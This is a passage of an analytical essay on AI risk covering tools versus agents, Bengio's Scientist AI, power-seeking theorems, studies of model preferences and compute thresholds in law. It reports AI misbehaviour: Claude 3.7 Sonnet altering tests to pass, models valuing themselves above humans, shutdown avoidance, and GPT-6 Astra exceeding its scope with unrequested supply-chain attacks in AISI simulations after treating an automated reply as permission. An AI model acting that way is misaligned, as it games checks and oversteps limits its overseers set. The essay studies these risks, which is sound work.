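Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year. He argued that an advisory planner was not obviously the best idea and left most of the difficulty in place, though he did not call it a bad one. A planner and an agent of equal ability both have to work out what the user wants, model the world and find good plans among far more possibilities than any computer could examine. Yudkowsky expected the two to be much more similar in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour.

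He used the Rubik's Cube to show that "calculating" an answer can take a great deal of work. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers needed about thirty years and new methods to establish that twenty moves are always enough and that some positions need all twenty. A planner meant to outdo humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would therefore have most of the abilities that make an agent powerful before anyone acted on its advice.

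The tool's report can also change what it describes. If the tool predicts that hospitals will run out of beds on Friday, frightened people may fill the beds on Thursday. A program that chose its wording to make its forecasts come true, or to leave the minister with particular beliefs, would be steering people even if it could only print text.

Whether a program built as a tool is rewarded for manipulating people depends on what it scores. A route planner scores routes, but not the driver's reaction to the display. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* observed that the consequences of producing a plan start to matter once the score covers the reactions of the people who read it. Such scoring rewards manipulation even if the program has no lasting desires. Developers can leave human reactions out of the score, but then they have no direct way to make the program prefer plans that people can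 understand.

Karnofsky answered that developers of ordinary software have solved this problem many times. Google Maps does not plan a route the way a person would, but people use it without trouble. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was weak because Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. Evidence from language models has since partly supported both views. They explain plans in fluent ordinary language, which looked very hard in 2012, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the plan.

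### Plans that make the planner an agent

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that, for almost any goal, one of the best plans is to turn the AI system into an agent with that goal. A good plan uses the resources available, and a very capable AI system would be a ministry's exceptional resource. In the epidemic, the top plan might be to connect the tool to the vaccine warehouses and let it redirect deliveries every hour. The plan might also make the tool an agent less openly, by needing so many adjustments that the ministry consults the tool all day and does whatever it recommends.

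Despite the title, the argument holds even for a tool that wants nothing. It requires a search that includes plans involving the tool, a scoring method that does not penalise those plans, and a person who approves them. Connecting the warehouses may even be the right decision. Armstrong also makes the much stronger claim that the tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people have programmed its preferences. But a tool that fitted Karnofsky's description would have no preferences about what happened to its plans.

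One commenter objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop would not create an agent that carried on, because that would disobey the instruction. Another replied that the instruction to suggest a plan and stop applies only to the tool, which could obey it and still suggest a plan that involves creating an agent. I think this answers the objection, but the minister would still have to sign the plan.

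 The ministry could forbid plans that use the tool, though the next best plan might be to hire another company's agent.

### Why users may prefer agents

Gwern expects users to make the change themselves, because agents are worth more to them. An investor doesn't want excellent advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds. She wants the money. A person who approves every step also limits the speed of the whole process. If approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, then even instantaneous computing can speed things up by at most:

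maximum speed-up = 1 / *h*

This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the ministry's computer needs six hours to produce a plan and officials need six to approve it, *h* is one half, and no improvement in the computer will more than double the pace. Once the computer needs only a minute, the officials account for nearly all the delay. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, says that keeping people in the loop already makes some medical tasks less efficient.

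In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 the programs increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Chess has a clear score, however, and a lost game does little damage. A health ministry has better reasons to accept delay, and the law may require it to. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That pressure comes from customers, so his argument doesn't assume that the software wants anything. Eric Drexler argues instead that narrow AI services will outcompete agents economically.

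### Do agents also learn better?

Gwern makes the less familiar argument that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a system that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose researchers want to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils. If they test samples at random temperatures, they will need on the order of a hundred. A system that chooses each temperature can start at 50, find out which half contains the answer, and keep halving the range until it finishes, after seven samples. On simple problems like this one, the number of samples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

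Systems can also choose which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to train on. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that didn't appear in those games.

These gains are real, but Gwern counts many things as actions. A program that examines one corner of a scan twice, or plays a million games against itself, does nothing to the outside world. Developers could train a system in both ways and still have it only display answers. Gwern's argument is stronger where learning requires experiments on real things or contact with real people, as research on an epidemic would. The argument doesn't assume that the system starts with goals, although training by reward might give it some.

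### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where an agent's intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares himself with Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke. Barak is much weaker than she is, but he is stronger when he drives a forklift, which supplies strength and has no purposes of its own.

Barak thinks large language models can supply intelligence in the same way. Developers spend most of the computation on training a model to predict how a text continues, and people can put many problems into that form. The result is a general problem-solver that any agent, human or software, can use. In a reply to Gwern, Barak agreed that agents were useful and that people would build them, but he thought they would consist mostly of a predictor with a light adapter on top. For the chatbot model GPT-3.5, he put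 the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9 per cent.

That share has probably fallen, because developers now do much more training by reward. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes the first "reasoning model" as roughly the first model trained as an agent, and notes that the length of coding tasks AI can attempt seems to have grown much faster after that model's release. The share of computation is also a poor guide to danger, because even a small part of training can determine what a system uses its abilities to do.

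A text predictor probably isn't entirely without goals either, because the writing it learns from is full of people pursuing goals. Barak himself says that GPT can "play" an agent if prompted to. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool might contain planning processes with dangerous aims was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated agents after training only on prediction.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

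Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, wants to train a predictor that does not imitate people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes without trying to change it or please anyone. Bengio and his colleagues propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

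The Scientist AI proposal treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent without having goals.

In July 2026 LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, published a mathematical safety case for the central component, the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

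The system first rewrites its training data to separate what people said from what is true. "The outbreak is under control" becomes "On 3 March a ministry spokesman said that the outbreak was under control". Only measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses keep a plain factual form. The claim that the outbreak was under control becomes a hypothesis, which may help explain why the spokesman said so. This is meant to make the Predictor treat human drives, such as the wish to survive, as facts about people rather than as a pattern to copy.

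The Predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement *y* is in a context *x*:

Q(*y* | *x*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, D)

Q is the Predictor's answer. P is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability someone would reach by correctly updating a set of prior beliefs on all the data, D. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. If the question is whether the epidemic will reach the capital by May, one statement might be that infected travellers have already arrived. People can read these statements as an explanation of the answer.

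Finally, separate software decides whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out (*p*₁) and if it does not (*p*₀), and withholds the answer if:

log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] > α

Here α is a limit that people set in advance. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 3 per cent, the difference is about 1.1. That is above an α of 0.5, so the system would not release the answer.

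Most of the safety case concerns training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never reward or select it for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. If a forecast of panic caused a panic, developers would not reward that version of the Predictor for being right. The panic could enter the data for a later version, but only as another event to explain. Developers of ordinary chatbots do nearly the reverse when they reward answers that people like, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals to this practice.

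Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They group possible Predictors by how far each one departs from the ideal answers, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

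Those numbers are illustrative, and the theorem does not supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a Predictor could assist a complicated catastrophe only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These are plausible arguments rather than measurements. The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished method, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that experiments to test the assumptions have so far only been proposed.

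The safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that the people behind the project have not thought through what would follow from success, and that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

AISafety.info points out that anyone can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep finding actions that make a goal more likely and to execute them. With a predictor, the ministry's programmers could write a loop like this:

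1. List the actions that the ministry's computers can perform.
2. Ask the Predictor how many infections would follow each one.
3. Perform the action with the lowest number.
4. Add the result to the Predictor's context and return to step 1.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that followed each action.

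The goal in this loop is in step 3, where a person wrote it and other people can read and change it, so the loop is not evidence that the Predictor has a hidden goal. This is much better than having a goal hidden in billions of weights. But the combined system could still be dangerous through instrumental convergence, even though its only goal is an instruction to pick the lowest number on a list. Suppose one of the available actions would stop officials from interrupting the program, and an interruption would lead to more infections. An accurate Predictor will give that action a low number, and step 3 will select it.

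The guardrail should block such an action if someone has set it to count the loss of human control as a harm. It also works only while it is connected, and whoever runs the software can disconnect it. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want security measures and regulation as well as technical safeguards. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

In practice, a few lines of software have not always been enough to turn a model into an agent. A model that evaluates long plans badly makes a poor agent when run in a loop, and developers have had to train models for agentic work as well as write scaffolding. A Predictor as good as the one Bengio and colleagues hope for would not have this weakness. The better it became at forecasting the results of actions, the less work it would take to make it an effective agent.

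### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, would use law as well as design to keep AI systems as tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that people build powerful AI tools but not systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. He considers systems that lack at least one of these properties much easier to manage. For example, a self-driving taxi is not general, and a system that answers hard questions in every science but does nothing until someone asks is not autonomous. Aguirre would have governments limit the computing power used to train and run models, and impose the heaviest legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

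This proposal has a weakness, because a user may be able to add autonomy in an afternoon with the loop, while generality and capability take years of work and huge amounts of computing power. A general and capable predictor could therefore comply with Aguirre's rule one day and break it the next. His limits on computing power would help, because they restrict generality and capability, which are hard to add later. A ban on autonomy alone would be much easier to evade, especially if anyone could download the weights.

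### How far developers and firms have moved to agents

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, and the first popular chatbots fitted his description fairly well. Developers have since deliberately moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, collects some of their announcements from 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". The page also argues that developers could not guarantee a docile tool even if they wanted one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests, which nobody had asked it to do.

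Science has also moved towards using agents, although Bengio thinks it can manage without them. The AI Scientist, an agent unrelated to Bengio's similarly named project, takes research from the first idea to a finished manuscript. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of the agent's manuscripts passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop, and *Nature* published an account of the agent in March 2026.

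METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

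Companies are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

AI developers are also using agents in their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, Help Net Security reported in September in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If Gwern's argument is right and people stay involved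 mainly because the agents need help, they will probably step back as the agents improve.

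## Does making a system larger make it more likely to pursue goals nobody gave it?

If people supervise agents less as the agents improve, it matters a good deal what the agents do without exact instructions. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI expect capable agents to gather resources and resist being switched off, even if nobody asked them to. Some also expect these tendencies to get worse as systems grow.

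"A goal nobody gave it" can refer to a means or to an end. If a delivery robot keeps away from its off switch so that it can finish its round, it has adopted a means nobody mentioned to serve an end its owner chose. If a robot came out of training with a tendency to keep the streets empty, whatever its orders, it would have an end of its own. The theory below is about means, while the experiments on language models mostly test for ends.

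### Why different goals might call for the same means

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, keep others from altering its goals, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers specifically counteract it, so the word implies no urge or feeling. Bostrom generalized the idea in *Superintelligence* and called it instrumental convergence.

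Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. The goal of fetching coffee and an accurate model of what the switch does are enough to make staying on useful, even if the robot has no attachment to its own existence.

How useful extra resources are depends on the goal. A robot that has to fetch one cup gains very little from controlling a power station, because it will finish the job before the power station could help. The thesis that AI systems will seek extra resources applies much more strongly to open-ended goals, such as keeping infections as low as possible for as long as possible, because more resources always help with those.

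Whether a system pursues goals nobody gave it also depends on how designers specify its goal. Russell and his colleagues have shown that a robot can have a reason to let its user switch it off if it is uncertain what the user wants and treats the user's reaching for the switch as evidence of those wants. This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what the user wants.

### Counting the options

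A small example shows why the argument doesn't need any particular goal. Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on and bring about one of three other outcomes. We know nothing about its preferences, so we draw a score for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4.

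With 99 further end states instead of three, staying on is best with probability 99/100. In general, for *n* further end states:

P(staying on is best) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

Being switched off is scored in the same way as every other outcome, so the scoring doesn't favour survival in itself. Staying on usually scores best because it can lead to more of the possible outcomes.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent takes actions that move it between states with certain probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect as much reward as possible.

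The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to any reward function, not just one drawn at random. They consider every way of shuffling the function's values among the states. Suppose the four outcomes in the example have the values 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them, and "off" gets the 5 in six of those, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, which is again 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with a certain symmetry, at least half of the shuffles make it optimal to keep more options open. The symmetry is roughly that anything the agent could do after the narrower choice has an equivalent after the wider one.

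They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [ V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*) ]

V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is taken over many reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3.

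An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown depends heavily on γ, the weight it gives to future rewards. An agent with a γ of 0 considers only the next state, so it gains nothing from keeping later options open. The tendency is clearest in agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. For most reward functions it is therefore best not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

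This isn't true by definition. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Seeking power can be a detour, just as going to a city's central station opens up more destinations but takes most people visiting the next village out of their way.

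### Objections to the theorems

The theorems concern agents that act optimally in simple worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated worlds, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Philosophers have also questioned how much would follow if those conclusions did carry over.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a perfectly rational agent has random desires, and works out what it would do. He finds that it would lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

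An agent with random preferences is slightly less likely to favour an option that leaves the outcome to chance. Suppose it can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and it scores each of the four outcomes at random between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two scores, and averages are seldom extreme, so it is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent each for A and B. This bias is real but hardly alarming. It may also work against power-seeking, because seizing a power station would give an agent more choices later but would also start a fight with an uncertain result.

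David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the theorems fall well short of showing that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That is a much stronger claim than that the agent prefers more options to fewer. In the small example, the system stays on and then settles in whichever end state it scores highest, which might be harmless.

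Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the theorems, but they don't show that real agents will be safe, because an agent could be dangerous even if no theorem predicts it.

The more practical problem is that training does not draw goals at random. Developers choose what to reward, test the result and change it when they dislike it. Suppose that 95 per cent of the time they produce a system that gives "off" the highest score whenever someone asks it to stop. The other 5 per cent of the time, the scores are random. With three possible end states besides "off", staying on scores highest with probability 0.05 × 3/4, or 3.75 per cent. With 99, the probability rises only to 4.95 per cent, so the developers' success rate matters far more than the number of options.

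But nobody knows the real success rate, and training can also push the other way. A developer who rewards an agent only for finishing tasks also rewards whatever keeps those tasks from being interrupted. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems are most useful as a warning that designers have to choose a goal that doesn't encourage power-seeking, because one chosen with no thought for power would probably favour avoiding shutdown.

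### What the theory implies about scale

In the small example, greater capability raises *n*, because a system that can write software, earn money and persuade people can bring about more end states than one that can only sort photographs. If a system already has a long-term goal that conflicts with being switched off, more capability gives it more reason to avoid shutdown and better ways to do so.

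But capability alone doesn't give a system a goal. The formula assumes a system that ranks end states and acts to reach the one it ranks highest. It doesn't apply to a predictor that ranks nothing, however large, or to a large model that produces text but has no way to act. A system's options also depend on its permissions. Giving a modest model the password to a bank account may widen its options more than doubling its number of weights would. Running more instances also widens them, particularly if the instances can work together.

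The theory leaves open whether training larger models tends to produce goals as well as abilities. Researchers have tried to find out by examining models of different sizes.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and five proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In each question, they gave a model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

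They then looked for a set of scores that would explain all of these choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot scores 1, a kayak scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot over the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues consider the model's preferences more coherent the better such scores fit its choices.

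The researchers found that more capable models chose more decisively and contradicted themselves less. One kind of contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans, and others in which a model's values ran against those of particular individuals. They also showed that developers can change such preferences. In a case study, adjusting a model's scores to match the values of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training.

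The study somewhat supports the idea that values become more definite as models improve. But the graph of cycles compares models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, not by their number of weights. Larger models usually score higher, but they may also have had better data and more careful post-training, and the graph can't show which of these made their answers more consistent.

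Because the method swaps the order of the options, a weak model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome exactly half the time and so be counted as indifferent. Some of the increase in decisiveness could therefore come from better models losing this habit.

Consistency is also a much weaker property than having a goal. A program that always picked the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle, and a set of scores would fit its choices perfectly, but it would do nothing to bring those outcomes about. To show that a model has goals in the sense that matters for danger, researchers would have to show that the same preferences guide what it does when it can act.

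*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looked at which real-world tasks models chose. Its main criticism of the earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues is that they mostly asked models to state preferences about abstract or unrealistic outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The newer study tested a wider range of models and again found that preferences were stronger and more coherent in the more capable ones.

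That replication makes it harder to dismiss the original finding as a product of strange questions. Other results are weaker. *AI Revealed Preferences*, another 2026 study, compared what models chose with what they said they preferred and found only moderate coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. If offering a model something it "prefers" doesn't change how hard it works, the preference may have little influence outside the test.

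### Are the failures of larger models systematic or erratic?

Alexander Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), approached the question through mistakes. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same direction each time, while a "hot mess" fails differently from one attempt to the next. They ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and divided the error into two parts:

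error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the correct result, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes come entirely from variance.

The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. They answered difficult science questions, fixed software bugs and responded to questions designed to detect unsafe attitudes. In all these settings, their failures became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

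Hägele and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones their failures were about as incoherent as those of smaller models, or more so. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers therefore expect failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

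This is good evidence against assuming that size automatically produces a single-minded agent, but incoherence is easy to misread because it measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, with 4 from bias and 6 from variance. Incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent even though the larger model's answers vary less, because bias falls even more than variance.

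A model can be biased without having a hidden goal. One that always gets the boiling point of ethanol wrong has a systematic error but no plan. A model could also have a low average error across thousands of ordinary tasks while pursuing a hidden goal in the rare cases where it has the opportunity.

Mazeika and Hägele can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model might have well-ordered preferences on average and still pursue them unsteadily through a 200-step task, much as people often stray from diets they want to keep.

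Erratic failures could also be dangerous if the agent has enough access, but they are less likely to accumulate than systematic ones. Scattered mistakes by many instances may partly cancel out, whereas instances of the same model share its systematic errors. Both studies looked at models working alone, so their results don't rule out that a group of erratic agents might correct one another and pursue a goal more steadily than any of its members.

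### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Tests of agents come closer to the behaviour people worry about. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was the newest and most capable of them. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity test to see whether they would attack targets that were not part of it. Another AI system simulated everything the models acted on, so no real computers were at risk. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what would happen without them.

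The attacks in question were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a completed, unrequested supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to a list of local targets. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside that list. This counts against the explanation that the model had simply misunderstood unclear instructions.

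Unlike the other two models, Astra often asked for permission first, which a system with no representation of the limits on its task would have had little reason to do. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A cautious assistant should ask, but treating an automated reply as consent removes most of the benefit.

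The people running the test gave Astra the goal of completing it, but they did not ask for the means it used. The results are therefore closer to instrumental convergence than to a system with strange final values. Someone who holds the instrument view could fairly call this a malfunction in following instructions, but in this malfunction the system looks for ways around the limits its users set, which a faulty route planner doesn't do.

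The figures in the table are for completed attacks, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect skill rather than willingness. Astra was the more capable model. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke in on every run it completed and Sol on none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

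Their training differed as well. OpenAI says its changes for Astra ranged from the data used in early training to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and its evaluations included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's results seem to conflict with that description. Both could be accurate, because a model might respect limits in everyday programming and ignore them in a hacking test, where the task is to attack systems. But because training, capability and setting all varied, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them, and it doesn't directly test the effect of size.

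Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the work. A model that thought the targets were fake might attack them more freely than it would real ones, or it might behave better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and points to earlier incidents in which models attacked real targets.

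### Training compute as a legal warning sign

Legislators have had to decide which AI models deserve special attention before anyone has settled these questions. Several have based that decision on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about:

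6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This would put it just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and therefore classify it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold this way on other grounds, such as its number of users.

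The same model would fall well below California's threshold. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, so legislators were considering loss of control as well as misuse.

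Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let small models outperform larger ones from a few years earlier, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it more time to work on each answer. She also thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. In her view, fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail to cover many of the risks they are meant to address.

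More recent evidence supports her point about computation after training. AISI reported in 2026 that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on how much compute they can use while working. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much compute an operator uses to run them, and a count of training operations doesn't capture that difference.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI got better returns from spending on post-training, including reinforcement learning, than from another very large initial training run. It expected the decrease to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute.

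Compute thresholds are defensible as a first filter. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Very few developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level spares almost all the others the paperwork. Regulators can then examine the models above the threshold more carefully.

Total training compute may be the wrong measure if the concern is goals that nobody intended. Under SB 53, an operation used to predict the next word of an encyclopaedia counts the same as one used to reward an agent for finishing a task by whatever route it finds. A developer could therefore shift a large share of that compute from prediction to reward without changing the total.

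## Is one large system more dangerous than many smaller ones?

Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, so a developer could stay below the thresholds by training many smaller models and connecting them. Researchers disagree about whether that would be safer than building one large system. They also don't always mean the same thing by "one system", which can refer to one decision-maker, one set of weights or one owner.

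### The case against a single system

One of Bostrom's central worries in *Superintelligence* is that a single system or project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". It could then establish a singleton, the single highest-level decision-making agency described earlier.

Whether anyone could get that far ahead depends on how fast AI improves, as well as on how many months separate the leader from the next project. Suppose that capability, however measured, doubles at a steady rate. The leader's advantage over its nearest rival is then:

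advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

An AI project with a six-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. These figures are invented, but Bostrom reasons similarly. He expects a single winner if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, and thinks several projects could keep pace if this takes years or decades.

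A lead doesn't automatically turn into domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom replies that human organisations hold back for reasons a superintelligent agent might not share, such as uncertainty and internal disagreement. His argument still requires a system with a goal that so much control would help it achieve, and it is unclear whether making a system larger gives it such a goal. The system would also have to use better software to gain power over factories and armies, which might take longer than its lead lasted.

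Even if the leading system never tried to dominate anyone, it would share the weakness of a singleton described earlier, because there might be no other system able to detect its mistakes or repair the damage.

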